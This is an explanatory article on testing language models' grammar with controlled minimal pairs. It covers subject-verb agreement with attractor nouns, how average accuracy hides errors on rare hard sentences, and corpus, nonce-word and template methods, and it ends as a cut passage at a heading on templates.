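# Testing neural networks for grammatical structure with controlled sentences instead of average accuracy

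## What is a targeted test of grammar?

A targeted test of grammar is a set of sentences that researchers choose or build to find out whether a computer model follows a particular grammatical rule. The models are mostly language models, which assign a probability to each possible next word, and so to whole sentences. Language models now write fluent prose, but that is weak evidence that they follow any given rule, because a cruder rule will usually produce the same words. For example, if a model matched every verb to the nearest noun, readers wouldn't notice until it wrote something like "the farmer near the parents smile" instead of "the farmer near the parents smiles". Targeted tests use sentences like this one, where the correct rule and the cruder rule produce different words.

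### What a language model outputs

After the words "the keys", a language model returns one number for every word in its vocabulary, and the numbers add up to 1. Linzen (2018), in *What can linguistics and deep learning contribute to each other?*, explains how a neural network comes by them, using the sentence "the cat is on the mat". After "cat" the network computes a probability for each possible continuation. The text continues with "is", and the training procedure adjusts the network's internal weights so that "is" will get a higher probability in a similar context. Nobody labels the nouns, and nobody marks any sentence as ungrammatical. (Current models work with pieces of words as well as whole ones. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-3, which splits "linguistics" into "ling", "u" and "istics". The arithmetic is the same.)

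The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it:

$P(w_1 \dots w_n) = P(w_1) \times P(w_2 \mid w_1) \times \dots \times P(w_n \mid w_1 \dots w_{n-1})$

Suppose a model gives "the" a probability of 1/4 at the start of a sentence, "keys" 1/64 after "the", "are" 1/2 after "the keys", and "lost" 1/8 after "the keys are". Multiplying these gives "the keys are lost" a probability of 1/4,096. Such products become tiny as sentences get longer, so researchers often use surprisal, the negative logarithm of a probability. In base 2, the four words have surprisals of 2, 6, 1 and 3 bits, for a total of 12 and an average of 3 per word. Perplexity is 2 raised to that average, here 8, which is equivalent to choosing among eight equally likely words at every step. Lower perplexity is better, and researchers usually compute it over a large body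 of text that they kept out of training.

A second model could assign "keys" a probability of 1/32 instead of 1/64, but after "the keys" assign 1/2 to "is" and only 1/4 to "are". The sentence's probability would still be 1/4,096 and its perplexity 8. The two models would score the same even though only the first gets agreement right, because the second model's better prediction of the noun offsets its error on the verb. Marvin and Linzen (2018), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, argue that perplexity lumps syntax together with meaning, context and common word combinations, and that because most sentences are grammatically simple, it mainly reflects how well a model predicts which words tend to go together.

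The experiments use a few types of model. An n-gram model predicts each word from a small, fixed number of preceding words. A recurrent network reads one word at a time and carries its internal state forward to the next step, which gives it a running memory. *Finding Structure in Time* (Elman, 1990) presented an influential early version. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) is a recurrent network with gates that control what the memory keeps and drops. A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, computes how much weight to give each earlier word for every prediction, instead of keeping a running memory.

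### Structural rules and linear rules

The standard example, from *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016), is "The keys to the cabinet are on the table." The verb is plural because it agrees with "keys", the head of the subject, which is the noun that the rest of the subject phrase modifies. "Cabinet" belongs to a smaller phrase inside the subject and does not affect the verb. Linguists call this arrangement of phrases within phrases hierarchical structure. "Agree with the head of the subject" is a structural rule, because applying it requires knowing which words form the subject. A linear rule, such as "agree with the most recent noun", refers only to word order, and here it would wrongly give "is". A noun like "cabinet", which stands between the head and the verb and has the opposite number from the head, is called an attractor.

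Linear rules are hard to rule out because they often give the right answer. The table shows how the structural rule and two linear rules apply to sentence openings like those Marvin and Linzen used.

| Opening | Head of the subject (correct) | Most recent noun | First noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| The farmer near the parent … | smiles | smiles | smiles |
| The farmer near the parents … | smiles | smile | smiles |
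| The bankers knew the officer … | smiles | smiles | smile |
| The bankers knew the officer near the parents … | smiles | smile | smile |

A model that completes the top line correctly could be following any of the three rules. Only the bottom line distinguishes the structural rule from both linear rules.

Agreement is also difficult because any number of words can separate a subject from its verb, as in "The building on the far right that's quite old and run down is…". No n-gram model with a fixed window can therefore capture agreement in general. Recurrent networks and transformers could in principle, and a good part of the research since 2016 has been about whether training on ordinary text leads them to do so.

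Researchers test a model's grammar with minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ in one respect and only one of which is grammatical. An example is "The author laughs" and "\*The author laugh" (linguists mark ungrammatical sentences with an asterisk). The model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

Researchers have studied agreement the most, but they also often test a few other phenomena, such as reflexive pronouns. A reflexive pronoun like "himself" has to match an antecedent, the noun it refers back to, within its own clause. So "The bankers thought the pilot embarrassed himself" is grammatical, but "\*The bankers thought the pilot embarrassed themselves" is not, even though the plural noun "bankers" comes earlier in the sentence.

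Negative polarity items are words like "ever" and "any" that, to a first approximation, must be within the scope of a negation. "No students have ever lived here" is grammatical, but "\*Most students have ever lived here" is not. Scope also depends on structure, as another of Marvin and Linzen's pairs shows: "No authors that the security guards like have ever been famous" and "\*The authors that no security guards like have ever been famous". A rule that required only a negative word somewhere before "ever" would accept both sentences. The second is ungrammatical because "no" is inside the relative clause, so its scope does not extend to "ever".

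In a filler-gap dependency, a word appears in one place but has its grammatical role in another. In Millière's example, "Who did you see at the library?", the filler "who" is the object of "see", and the gap is the position after "see", where an object would normally stand. The filler and gap can be far apart, as in "Who did you hear that Mary saw?" But some structures, which linguists call islands, block the dependency. A clause that depends on a noun is an island, so "\*Who did you hear the rumour that Mary saw?" is ungrammatical, even though its intended meaning is clear.

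### Grammaticality, acceptability and probability

Probabilities can be used to study grammar, even though being probable and being grammatical are different properties. Noam Chomsky drew this distinction in 1957. English speakers hear "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as nonsense but well formed, while "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless" is not well formed. Chomsky argued, in a passage quoted in Wikipedia's *Colorless green ideas sleep furiously*, that neither string had presumably ever occurred in English, so any statistical model would have to rule out both on the same grounds. This objection holds for a model that only counts whole sentences. Modern language models give some probability to every string, including those absent from their training text, and they need not give the two orders the same probability.

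Lau, Clark and Lappin (2016), in *Grammaticality, Acceptability, and Probability*, distinguish three easily confused notions. Grammaticality depends on the speaker's underlying knowledge, and nobody can observe it directly. Researchers measure acceptability by asking people to rate sentences; it comes in degrees, and grammar is only one of the things that affect it. A sentence's probability is the chance that a sentence drawn at random will be that one. "I saw a cat" and "I saw a yak" are about equally acceptable, but the second is much less probable because "yak" is a rare word. Length can also make a sentence improbable without making it unacceptable. Native speakers gave a mean rating of 3.69 out of 4 to one long sentence that occurs once among the nearly five million in the British National Corpus, though its probability must be far below one in five million.

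A probability cut-off cannot separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones either. Lau and colleagues point out that if every grammatical sentence had a probability of at least 0.01, there could be at most 100 of them, since the total cannot exceed 1. Any other positive cut-off also allows only finitely many sentences, and a language has no such limit. Lau and colleagues do accept that, other things being equal, acceptable sentences are more probable than unacceptable ones. A minimal pair is an attempt to make other things equal. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) stress in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* that these include the message the two sentences convey.

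For people, too, a sentence's acceptability can differ from its grammaticality. *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure* (Elman, 1991) compares "the cat the dog the mouse saw chased ran away" with "the planet the astronomer the university hired saw exploded". Both are grammatical and have the same structure, but most readers will find the second easier because its meaning helps them work out who did what. Speakers also sometimes say "the keys to the cabinet is", though they would correct it if someone pointed it out.

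Linguists describe such cases by distinguishing competence, the underlying knowledge of a rule, from performance, what a speaker does on a given occasion. A person who breaks off mid-sentence because the phone rings still knows the grammar. The distinction matters for networks because a test measures only performance, so any claim about competence is an inference. Many theoretical linguists take competence to be categorical, so that a sentence is either in the language or out of it. Lau and colleagues argue that competence may itself be probabilistic, but concede that their experiments do not rule out the categorical view. Minimal pairs can be used without settling this dispute, since they require only that one sentence be better formed than the other.

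### Where the method came from

Since the 1950s, linguists have tested their theories mainly against speakers' judgments of invented sentences. They invent sentences because the ones that would decide between two theories tend to combine several phenomena and may never occur in recorded speech. Targeted tests apply this method to neural networks, usually replacing the speaker's judgment with a probability from the network.

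Elman's 1991 experiment already contains much of the idea. Elman trained a small recurrent network to predict the next word in sentences from a miniature English with 23 vocabulary items. The network received each word as an arbitrary code, so nothing in the input marked "boy" and "boys" as related, or one of them as plural. Training began with simple sentences and gradually added relative clauses until three-quarters of the sentences had them, because the network had failed in pilot runs when it was given the full range at once. On new sentences, its predictions came close to the true probabilities on average (a mean cosine of 0.852, where 1 would be a perfect match). Elman noted that such overall measures don't show how the network does on each specific problem, and looked at particular sentences instead. After "boys who mary chases", the network predicted a plural verb to agree with "boys",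 despite the singular "mary" and "chases" in between. It did not predict a noun there, although "chases" normally needs an object after it, because "boys" had already filled that role.

Elman's language was very small, and the test sentences came from the same grammar as the training sentences. Elman also presented sample sentences as representative instead of counting errors over a whole set. The experiment showed that a recurrent network could learn agreement across a clause from word sequences alone, but it could not show that one would do so from real text.

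The case against relying on a single average came from work on parsers, programs that assign a sentence its grammatical structure. By 2009 the best of them scored over 90% on the standard newspaper test. Rimell, Clark and Steedman (2009), in *Unbounded Dependency Recovery for Parser Evaluation*, ran five parsers on about 700 sentences containing seven kinds of filler-gap and similar constructions. The parsers recovered between 25% and 59% of the relevant links between words. The Stanford parser found 75% of them in relative clauses like "the instrument that measures depth", but only 1% in clauses like "the paper I wrote", where "paper" is the object of "wrote" and there is no "that" or "which". Its designers had not built it to recover such long-distance links, but this weakness was not visible in its respectable overall score, because each construction is too rare to move the average much.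 Rimell and colleagues argued that these errors would still matter to users, for example someone who asks "What do frogs eat?" and gets the answer "Herons".

In a workshop proposal, Rimell and Yuret (2010) called for "targeted" evaluation. They observed that parsing accuracy seemed to have stuck at around 90% and that the field needed to know what parsers were getting wrong in the remaining 10%. *Parser Evaluation over Local and Non-Local Deep Dependencies in a Large Corpus* (Bender, Flickinger and colleagues, 2011) widened the testing to ten phenomena and seven parsers, with 100 Wikipedia sentences for each phenomenon. Every parser recovered less than 10% of at least one type of link between words. Several of the hard cases involved words close together, so distance was not always the cause. For example, in "Original copies are very hard to find", "copies" is the object of "find". Four of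 the parsers connected "hard" to "find" in 70 to 85% of sentences like this, but only two of the seven represented the link between "find" and "copies" at all.

An evaluator can check a parser's analysis of a sentence against the correct one. Because a language model outputs only probabilities, the evaluator has to present sentences in a way that makes those probabilities informative. Linzen and colleagues did this in 2016 by giving an LSTM the words of a sentence up to the verb and comparing the probabilities of the verb's singular and plural forms.

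## Why can high accuracy on ordinary text hide missing grammar?

High accuracy on ordinary text can hide missing grammar because cruder rules give the right answer in most sentences. In about 95% of the Wikipedia sentences in Linzen and colleagues' 2016 study, no noun that differs in number from the subject comes between the subject and its verb. A network that matched every verb to the most recent noun would get nearly all of these right, so it could fail on all the remaining sentences and still average about 95%.

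### The 2016 experiment

Linzen and colleagues collected Wikipedia sentences of fewer than 50 words that contained a present-tense verb. They cut each sentence off just before the verb and had a network predict whether the verb would be singular or plural. The original verb gave the correct answer, so nobody had to identify the subject to check a prediction, and a program could generate about 1.35 million of these problems. They used only about 121,500 problems for training and 13,500 for validation (checking progress during training). They kept the other 1.21 million, a much larger share than usual, for testing because a smaller test would have included too few examples of rare constructions.

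The network was an LSTM with 50 units. It received each word as an arbitrary code, without the spelling, so it could not use the "s" at the end of "keys" and had to learn from the examples which nouns are plural. After it read the last word before the verb, a simple classifier turned its internal state into a prediction. The researchers trained the network 20 times from different random starting points and averaged the error rates.

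For comparison, a network of the same kind was trained on the nouns alone, so it received "The keys to the cabinet" as "keys cabinet". One version received only common nouns, and another also received pronouns and names. A noun-only network can learn which nouns are plural and what order they came in, but it has no prepositions, verbs or words like "that" to show how the nouns are related. Its score therefore estimates how accurate a model can be with almost no syntactic information.

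A network that sees only the nouns in a sentence can still choose the right grammatical number most of the time. The network given only common nouns was wrong in 4.2% of the test sentences and the one given all nouns in 4.5%, compared with 0.83% for the full network. Someone who saw only the common-noun network's score of 95.8% correct might reasonably conclude that it had learned agreement.

The difference became much clearer when Linzen and colleagues sorted the test sentences by what stood between the subject and the verb. With no nouns in between, the full network's error rate barely rose as the gap grew to 15 words. An intervening noun of the same number as the subject also had little effect, raising the error rate for singular subjects from 0.4% to 0.7%. Attractors, which are intervening nouns of the opposite number, had a far larger effect.

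| Test sentences | Errors, full network | Errors, noun-only networks |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.83% | 4.2–4.5% |
| Last noun before the verb is an attractor | 5.4–6.5% | 40–46.4% |
| Four attractors | 17.6% | up to 84% |

The full network is less than 4 percentage points better than the noun-only networks across all sentences, but about 66 points better on sentences with four attractors. On those sentences, a noun-only network makes 84% errors, compared with 50% for random guessing. Its input contains one noun of the right number and four of the wrong number, and its prediction usually matches the four. The full network also makes more errors as attractors accumulate, but it still gets more than 80% of the four-attractor sentences right, even though its training data can have included very few of them (about 56, if the training sentences had the same mix as the test sentences).

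The four-attractor figures come from sentences in which every noun between the subject and the verb has the opposite number from the subject. "The roses in the vase by the door are red" has two attractors, "vase" and "door". Linzen and colleagues left out sentences like "The roses in the vase by the chairs are red", because the plural "chairs" might cancel the effect of "vase".

The error rate also depended on the type of phrase containing the attractor. In sentences with exactly one attractor and no other noun between the subject and the verb, the full network made 3.2% errors with no relative clause, 9.9% with a relative clause that began with a word like "that", and 25% with a relative clause that lacked such a word, as in "The landmarks this article lists here are…". Relative clauses are hard because the attractor is often the subject of its own verb ("article lists"), so a network that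 matched the main verb to the most recent subject would go wrong. The jump from 9.9% to 25% suggests that the network relied heavily on "that" and similar words to detect the clause. An error rate of 25% isn't much better than the 32% that a model would get over the whole test set by always answering "singular".

The researchers also wrote sentence openings to test the network. "The toys of the boy" and "The toys that the boy" differ by one word, but the next verb has to agree with "toys" after the first opening and with "boy" after the second. The network got all 40 openings with "of" right, and 37 of the 40 with "that". It failed on a longer one, "The houses that the man from the office across the street", where the next verb should be singular to agree with "man". Its prediction was correct just after "man" but drifted back to the plural over the words that followed.

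Some of the errors had little to do with attractors. The network treated "conservation refugees" as singular, apparently because it took "conservation" for the head. It also predicted a plural verb after "The ship that the player drives", which has no plural noun, possibly because "drives" can be one. Another writer had used a singular verb in "5 paragraphs is pretty lengthy", so the network's plural prediction counted as a mistake. A wrong answer in this test can therefore mean that the network picked the wrong subject, or picked the right one and misjudged its number.

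### Training without grammatical labels

Predicting a verb's number is a favourable task for learning agreement because every training example includes the correct number. Language models are trained without this label, so Linzen and colleagues trained 50-unit LSTMs on four objectives, ranging from direct supervision about the verb to none.

| Objective | What the network reads | What it learns from | Errors overall |
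|---|---|---|---|
| Number prediction | The words before the verb | "Singular" or "plural" | 0.83% |
| Verb inflection | The words before the verb, and the verb in its singular form | "Singular" or "plural" | 0.8% |
| Grammaticality judgment | A whole sentence, with the verb's number switched in half the cases | "Grammatical" or "ungrammatical" | 2.5% |
| Language modelling | The words so far | The next word | 6.78% |

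Giving the network the upcoming verb helps slightly, since in "People from the capital often eat pizza" only people are likely to eat. In the grammaticality task, the training labels mark a sentence as ungrammatical without identifying the word that causes the error, yet the network still made fewer errors than the noun-only networks.

The researchers tested the language model by comparing the probabilities it gave to the two verb forms. It made about eight times as many errors as the number-prediction network and also more than the noun-only networks, although those had the advantage of direct training on number. On sentences with attractors, the language model was slightly better than the noun-only networks but still worse than chance on the hardest sentences. It therefore ranked below two networks in overall accuracy even though they handled attractors even less well.

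The language model's small size might have explained its errors. It had to assign probabilities to 10,000 words with the same 50 units that the other networks used to choose between two answers. Linzen and colleagues therefore tested a much larger LSTM that Google researchers had trained on a billion words. It had 1.04 billion parameters (adjustable weights), almost 2,000 times as many as the small model, and excellent perplexity for its time. But with a single attractor its error rate was still 28.5%, compared with 32.6% for the small model on the same sentences. With four attractors it did worse than always guessing "singular". The researchers concluded that learning to predict words is not enough by itself to teach a network agreement, and that developers who need agreement should add training aimed directly at grammar.

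### The arithmetic of averages

Overall accuracy is a weighted average. If $s_k$ is the share of test sentences that belong to type $k$, and $a_k$ is a model's accuracy on that type, the overall accuracy is

$A = s_1 a_1 + s_2 a_2 + \dots + s_n a_n$

A sentence type that makes up 5% of a test set can change overall accuracy by at most 5 percentage points, however important it is for telling one rule from another.

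Suppose that 95% of sentences have no attractor, and that in the other 5% every noun between the subject and the verb is an attractor. A model that always makes the verb agree with the most recent noun gets only the sentences without attractors right, so its overall accuracy is 95%. The table compares it with two other invented models.

| Invented model | No attractor (95% of sentences) | Attractors (5%) | Overall |
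|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the most recent noun | 100% | 0% | 95% |
| Makes occasional errors everywhere | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Makes errors only without attractors | 94% | 100% | 94.3% |

The model that gets every attractor sentence wrong has the same average accuracy as one that gets 95% of them right, and a higher average than one that gets them all right.

These invented shares are close to the real ones. Kuncoro, Dyer and colleagues (2018) published a count of the attractors in the 2016 test set in *LSTMs Can Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies Well, But Modeling Structure Makes Them Better*. Dividing 500 by a type's share gives the number of sentences a researcher would have to draw at random to expect 500 of that type. For the 5% in the illustration, that is 10,000 sentences.

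| Attractors | Sentences in the test set | Share | Random sentences needed for 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,146,330 | 94.7% | about 530 |
| 1 | 52,599 | 4.3% | about 11,500 |
| 2 | 9,380 | 0.77% | about 65,000 |
| 3 | 2,051 | 0.17% | about 295,000 |
| 4 | 561 | 0.05% | about 1.1 million |
| 5 | 159 | 0.01% | about 3.8 million |

If the number-prediction network had got every four-attractor sentence wrong, instead of 17.6% of them, it would have made about 460 more errors in a test of 1.21 million sentences. Its overall error rate would have risen from 0.83% to 0.87%, and few readers of a results table would have paid attention to such a small change.

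A small random sample also contains too few hard sentences to measure accuracy on them precisely, even if someone sorts them out. A sample of 1,000 would contain about 53 sentences with at least one attractor and probably none with four. If a model got half of those 53 right, the 95% margin of error on its score would be about plus or minus 13 points. With 500 hard sentences, the margin would be about 4 points.

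For this reason, Linzen and colleagues recommended choosing test sentences by their grammatical complexity. When they tested Google's model, they drew 500 sentences for each number of attractors, which also saved computing time. At about five seconds per sentence, 500 sentences took about 42 minutes, while the full test set would have taken 70 days.

### The retests

In less than two years, Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) overturned the 2016 study's conclusion about language modelling. For *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, they trained LSTMs on Wikipedia purely as language models and searched carefully for good training settings. Their main tests used other sentences, some of them nonce sentences (grammatical but meaningless), but they also ran one of their LSTMs on the 2016 set. They included every sentence with three attractors (1,329) or four (347)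 whose words the model knew. They removed 187 test sentences that the model had already seen, since the training text and the test both came from Wikipedia. The LSTM made far fewer errors than Google's model had in 2016, and came close to the 2016 network trained directly on grammatical number. Gulordava and colleagues credited careful tuning, but left the question of which differences had mattered to later work.

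To investigate the causes further, Kuncoro and colleagues trained new language models with different numbers of units on the 2016 training text and reran Google's model. The table gives error rates by number of attractors. Kuncoro and colleagues read the figures marked "about" from a chart in the 2016 paper.

| Language model | 1 attractor | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 LSTM, 50 units | 32.6% | about 50% | about 65% | about 70% |
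| New LSTM, 50 units | 8.0% | 15.7% | 26.1% | 34.7% |
| New LSTM, 150 units | 4.5% | 9.0% | 14.3% | 17.6% |
| New LSTM, 350 units | 3.0% | 5.7% | 9.7% | 13.8% |
| Google's LSTM, rerun | 8.0% | 14.0% | 21.8% | 20.0% |

Kuncoro and colleagues emphasised model size, and their results partly support this. Going from 50 to 350 units cut the error rate with four attractors from 34.7% to 13.8%. With 150 units, a language model matched the 17.6% error rate of the 2016 number-prediction network, without being trained on labels for number. But size cannot explain why one 50-unit model had an error rate of 32.6% with one attractor and another only 8.0%. Both models had the same training text, so the improvement must have come from the way the researchers trained the second.

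Both groups downloaded the same trained model from Google, yet its error rate on sentences with one attractor was 28.5% in 2016 and 8.0% in 2018. Chance differences between two samples of 500 sentences are far too small to account for that gap. The most likely explanation is that the two groups ran the test differently. If so, the strongest evidence in 2016 that larger models and more data would not help was partly a result of how the test was run.

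These LSTMs had not fully mastered agreement. Linzen pointed out in 2018 that even the larger ones made about ten times as many errors with four attractors as with none. The test set also allows a shortcut. In a talk about their paper, Kuncoro and colleagues reported that the subject is the first noun in around 80% of the sentences with multiple attractors, so a model that always agreed with the first noun would get at least that many right. A low error rate on these sentences therefore shows that a model doesn't just agree with the nearest noun, but it doesn't show that the model uses the sentence's structure to find the subject.

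Goldberg (2019), in *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities*, tested BERT, an early transformer from Google, on the 2016 sentences. Goldberg, who had co-written the 2016 study, expected BERT to do worse than LSTMs because it has no running memory and learns about word order only from a position code attached to each word. Instead, the smaller of two versions chose the right verb in 97% of sentences, both with one attractor and with four. The 350-unit LSTM's error rate more than quadrupled between one attractor and four.

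The levels are not strictly comparable, as Goldberg acknowledged. BERT predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides, so it could use the rest of the sentence. Its training text was larger and included Wikipedia, where the test sentences came from. Goldberg also altered the test somewhat by dropping all sentences in which the verb was "is" or "are", since the words after them often reveal the number (as "tools" does in "the keys are tools"), and those with verbs missing from BERT's vocabulary. Only 254 sentences with four attractors remained. These differences do not restore the claim that a network cannot learn agreement from predicting words, because the LSTM retests had already undermined it under conditions much closer to the original.

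### What the averages still hid

The 2016 study's conclusion about averages held up in the retests because it depends on how rare hard sentences are, not on how well a particular network does. Kuncoro and colleagues tested an LSTM that reads letters instead of words. Its error rate was 1.2% on sentences without attractors, compared with 1.3% for the 350-unit word model. With four attractors, its error rate was 27.8%, about twice the word model's 13.8%. Weighted by how common each number of attractors is in the test set, the overall error rates are about 1.5% for the letter model and 1.4% for the word model. Judged by these averages alone, the two models would seem equally good at agreement.

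Averages can also hide what happens during training. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (Michaelov and Arnett, 2025) tracked small transformers, with 14 million to 410 million parameters, using copies saved at successive stages of training. Each model had ten versions that differed only in their random starting points and the order of the training text. The test sentences combined singular and plural subjects with singular and plural nouns between the subject and verb, as in "the athletes near the bike".

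Early on, the models nearly always chose "is" over "are" because it is the more frequent word, so they got almost every singular subject right and almost every plural one wrong. Then, roughly between training steps 128 and 512, they began to go by the noun just before the verb. Accuracy rose sharply for plural subjects, except those followed by a singular noun, and fell sharply for singular subjects followed by a plural noun. Performance improved on all types of sentence only after that. Average accuracy stayed nearly flat at first, sometimes dipped, and began to climb somewhere between steps 256 and 512. During the flat stretch, the models moved from one wrong rule to another, but the average barely changed because gains on some sentences offset losses on others. Michaelov and Arnett describe their analysis as exploratory, and it covers only English agreement with attractors in prepositional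 phrases.

Researchers still separate test sentences by their attractors, although the error rates of LSTMs are now mainly of historical interest. *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026) uses a template with zero to three attractors because people and language models generally make more errors as the number rises. *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (2026) leaves out LSTMs because it is unclear what a comparison with recent large transformers would mean. All the transformers it covers favour the correct verb in sentences about a slogan on a poster. After a singular subject, however, a plural attractor ("the slogan on the posters") lowers the surprisal of the incorrect "were" by about 2.4 bits, which makes that word roughly five times as probable as it is after "the slogan on the poster". A model can shift that far towards the wrong verb without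 any change in its accuracy, as long as it still prefers the right one.

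## How are hard test sentences built so that only grammar solves them?

Researchers get hard test sentences by selecting them from real text, replacing the words in real sentences, or writing a pattern that a program fills in. They always want a sentence on which simpler rules, such as making the verb agree with the nearest noun, give the wrong answer. None of these methods removes every such shortcut, so the meaning of a score depends on which ones remain.

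| Method | What it controls | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting from a corpus | How many nouns come before the verb, and whether they are singular or plural | Hard sentences are rare, and their meaning may still give the answer away |
| Replacing content words | Clues from meaning and from familiar word combinations | Sentences become odd, ambiguous or even ungrammatical |
| Generating from templates | The exact structure, and the mix of singular and plural nouns | Sentences are repetitive, and a flaw in a pattern affects all of them |

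### Selecting sentences from a corpus

Linzen and colleagues used this method in 2016. They sorted the Wikipedia sentences by their attractors, using a parser to identify the subject and the words between it and the verb. These are real sentences, and they include combinations that a researcher might never think to invent.

Marvin and Linzen point out that parsing errors become more likely as constructions get more complex. Researchers can avoid these errors by using only sentences that linguists have analysed by hand, but those collections are small and may contain few or no examples of a rare construction.

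Selection also leaves the choice of words to chance. In the 2016 experiment, the network had a vocabulary of 10,000 words, and a grammatical tag replaced any rarer word. The tags distinguish singular nouns from plural ones, so for 7.1% of the subjects the network didn't have to learn the noun's number.

Since published text contains few ungrammatical sentences, researchers have to write the ungrammatical half of each pair. Changing the verb is enough for agreement, but negative polarity items like "ever" take more editing. *BLiMPPI* (2026) describes a program that finds these items in treebanks, which are collections of sentences with their grammatical structure marked. The program then deletes the negation or, if it can't delete the negative word, replaces it with a positive one. Such a replacement would turn "Nobody has ever complained" into "\*Everybody has ever complained".

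### Replacing the content words

In "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", a network could choose "bark" over "barks" because dogs bark and neighbourhoods don't. It would need to know which nouns go with which verbs, but not which noun is the subject. Any natural sentence may contain such a clue, and sorting sentences by their attractors does not remove it. Gulordava and colleagues raised this objection to the 2016 test and removed the clue by replacing the content words with random ones.

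"Colorless Green Recurrent Networks Dream Hierarchically" takes its test constructions from treebanks of Italian, English, Hebrew and Russian. A program searched the treebanks for pairs of grammatically linked words that always agree in number, so the constructions didn't have to be chosen in advance. It recorded the category of each word and of the phrases between them, as in "the girl the boys like is", where a clause separates the noun from its verb. It kept a construction only if at least three words separated the pair, the two words matched in number in every example, and there were at least ten singular and ten plural examples. This excludes verbs and their objects, since "sees" can take either "the dog" or "the dogs".

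The program then made nine nonce variants of each sentence. It replaced every noun, verb, adjective, adverb, name and numeral with a random word of the same category and the same grammatical form, and left words like "the", "it" and "and" alone. Here is one of the results:

- Original: "It presents the case for marriage equality and states…"
- Nonce: "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds…"

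The network reads the nonce sentence through "and", and passes if it gives "finds" a higher probability than "find" as the next word. Facts about shuttles or insurance don't help. The verb has to be singular because "and" joins it to "stays", whose subject is "it".

For each language, Gulordava and colleagues trained separate LSTMs and averaged the results of the five with the lowest perplexity. They compared these LSTMs with three simpler models: a rule that always picks the more frequent of the two forms, a 5-gram model, and an LSTM limited to five words at a time. The table gives accuracy on original sentences first, then on nonce sentences.

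| | Italian | English | Hebrew | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constructions | 8 | 2 | 18 | 21 |
| Original sentences | 119 | 41 | 373 | 442 |
| More frequent form | 54.6 / 54.1% | 65.9 / 42.5% | 67.8 / 63.1% | 60.2 / 54.0% |
| 5-gram model | 63.9 / 52.8% | 63.4 / 43.4% | 72.1 / 61.7% | 73.5 / 56.8% |
| Five-word LSTM | 81.8 / 78.0% | 70.2 / 58.2% | 90.9 / 77.5% | 91.5 / 85.7% |
| Full LSTM | 92.1 / 85.5% | 81.0 / 74.1% | 94.7 / 80.8% | 96.1 / 88.8% |

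On nonce sentences, the 5-gram model does about as well as always picking the more frequent form, so familiar word sequences no longer help. The full LSTM loses between 6.6 and 13.9 percentage points of accuracy. Meaning or familiar word combinations had evidently helped it to some extent, but it keeps most of its accuracy without them.

On Hebrew and Russian nonce sentences, the five-word LSTM comes within about 3 points of the full LSTM, which suggests that many of these sentences don't require a long memory. The words in a pair are only 3.6 to 4.5 words apart on average, depending on the language, and a five-word window can hold both when there are three words between them. Nearby words can also indicate the correct number. In the Italian phrase "un film inutile ma almeno festivo e giovanile" ("a useless but at least festive and youthful film"), the test is whether "giovanile" agrees with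 "inutile", but the closer adjective "festivo" is singular too. Random replacement preserves such clues because it keeps the grammatical endings. In English, which has few such endings, the full LSTM is 16 points better than the five-word LSTM on nonce sentences.

The English figures are the least secure, however, because they come from only 41 original sentences. Each of those sentences is worth 2.4 points, and the 95% margin of error on the score of 81.0% is about 12 points. The English average also combines two opposite changes. When nonce words replaced the real ones, accuracy fell from 89.6% to 68.7% for nouns and verbs with a clause between them, but rose from 67.5% to 82.5% for pairs of verbs joined by a word like "and". (The averages imply about 25 original sentences with a clause and 16 with joined verbs.)

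Gulordava and colleagues trace the low score on joined verbs to ambiguous sentences such as "if you have any questions or need/needs", where "needs" could be a noun, so it isn't necessarily wrong. When their program replaced words to make the nonce versions, it avoided words that often belong to more than one category, so those versions contained fewer of these ambiguities. Replacing words therefore made the test of joined verbs fairer, as well as making its sentences less meaningful.

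People also make more agreement errors on nonce sentences than on original ones. Gulordava and colleagues gave all 1,190 Italian sentences to native speakers online, mixed with an equal number of other sentences to make the purpose less obvious. The speakers saw each sentence up to the tested word and chose between its singular and plural forms. They were right 94.5% of the time on original sentences and 88.4% on nonce sentences, compared with 92.1% and 85.5% for the LSTMs. The speakers know how agreement works in Italian, yet their accuracy fell 6.1 points, almost as much as the LSTMs' 6.6, so a drop of this size is weak evidence that a network lacks the rule.

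Part of the drop comes from ambiguities that the nonsense creates. In "orto di regolamenti davvero pedonale" ("truly pedestrian orchard of rules"), the expected adjective is the singular "pedonale", which agrees with "orto". But a reader can just as well take the rules to be pedestrian, and then the plural "pedonali" is correct. On nonce sentences with this structure, people gave the expected answer 79.4% of the time and the LSTMs 76.9%. In meaningful sentences, usually only one reading makes sense, and people scored 91.5%.

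Random replacement can also break rules other than the one under test. "Stay" doesn't normally take an object, so "It stays the shuttle" is arguably ungrammatical as well as meaningless. *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks* (Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues, 2023) proposed a stricter procedure, which replaces a word only with one that occurs elsewhere in the treebank in the same grammatical surroundings. For example, it replaces a verb that has an object with another verb that has one. The program also corrects details such as the choice between "a" and "an".

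People who rated sentences without knowing their source found far more of the stricter ones grammatical.

| Language | Sentences rated | Grammatical, 2018 procedure | Grammatical, stricter procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 39 | 36% | 78% |
| German | 153 | 10% | 73% |
| French | 30 | 0% | 87% |

The samples are small, with one rater for French and two for each of the other languages, and of the three languages, Gulordava and colleagues had tested only English. The faults don't invalidate their comparison, because "It stays the shuttle… and finds" and "It stays the shuttle… and find" share the same misuse of "stays" and differ only in the number of the last verb. But networks and speakers had to apply the agreement rule in sentences that often had other errors, which may have lowered both scores.

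### Generating sentences from templates

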